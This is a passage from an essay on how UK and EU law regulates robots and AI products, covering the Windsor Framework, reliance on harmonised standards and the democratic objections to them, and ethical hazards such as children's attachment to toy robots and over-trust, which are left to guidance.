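In the United Kingdom, a robot maker's legal duties can depend heavily on where it sells the robot. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that the Machinery Regulation is on the list of EU laws in the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU product rules in force in Northern Ireland. Great Britain has its own machinery regulations from 2008, which are based on the older EU directive and were not written with learning machines in mind.

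British security law is also narrower. A 2022 Act and its regulations ban easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer products and require their makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. A maker can comply by stating a very short period, whereas the EU normally requires five years of updates. The British rules are easier for a small company to follow, but they leave more of the risk with owners and their visitors.

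### When a standard counts as proof

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set goals, such as preventing injuries from moving parts, and leave most of the numbers to standards. If the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume a machine following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A maker can also prove compliance in another way, and an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that the machine is dangerous.

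EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards for AI existed yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* allows makers to use standards recognised under the AI Act.

The democratic objection to safety standards is that they give committees power over moral questions. When a committee chooses which volunteers' pain threshold sets the limit on a robot arm's force, it decides how much pain employers may expose workers to. Nobody elected its members, many of whom work for manufacturers, and a trade union or patients' group may be unable to pay someone to attend three years of meetings. Following the standard is usually the cheapest way to satisfy the law, so a voluntary limit can become the rule in practice. People have often had to pay to read these standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest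 in access to such standards, in a case that mainly concerned toys.

Defenders reply that elected lawmakers set the goals and committees only work out how to meet them. A parliament would be bad at choosing the stiffness of a collision sensor, and it could not update hundreds of technical limits whenever the evidence changed. The Commission decides whether to cite a standard, while member states and the European Parliament can object to it. EU rules require standards bodies to encourage consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part. If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can in some cases write common specifications itself. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns changes to the rules on such specifications in several laws, including the Machinery Regulation.

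The reply works well for measurement methods but less well for limits, because a lawmaker who requires a machine to be "safe" has not decided whether one worker in four may feel pain. Committees will still have to propose such limits, because they know what machines and bodies can withstand. They could publish each limit that rests on a value judgement, along with the alternatives they rejected and who would bear the consequences of the choice. The Commission could consult the public on those few limits before citing the standard. Workers could then object without having to understand the collision formula.

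### Hazards that the law leaves to guidance

EU law restricts some ethical hazards. The AI Act bans some seriously harmful manipulation, including some that exploits children's vulnerability, and generally requires makers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Machinery Regulation mentions psychological stress from working with machines, and the Product Liability Directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised.

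Many of the ethical hazards listed in BS 8611 fall below these thresholds. A child can know that her bear is a machine and still believe that it loves her. An old man may slowly lose confidence in his own feelings, as participants in the Ari workshop feared, without having a diagnosable illness. No general rule in these four laws stops a toymaker from rewarding daily play with gems, or requires a care home to make up for the human company that a robot replaces. The laws also don't cover the loss of porters' jobs, which falls under employment law.

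Over-trust depends partly on training, and the EU has relaxed its rules on this. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies a burden, but nurses, for example, may now get less training in when not to rely on a robot.

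There are good reasons to keep some of these hazards out of binding law. Nobody has an agreed measure of over-trust, and a ban on toys that seem affectionate would be hard to apply because even an ordinary teddy bear can seem affectionate. Guidance can also change faster than regulation. But some of the remedies are specific enough for an inspector to check, such as a time limit that switches the toy off or a chatbot that never claims to be sad. Lawmakers could require these without having to measure over-trust or define affection.
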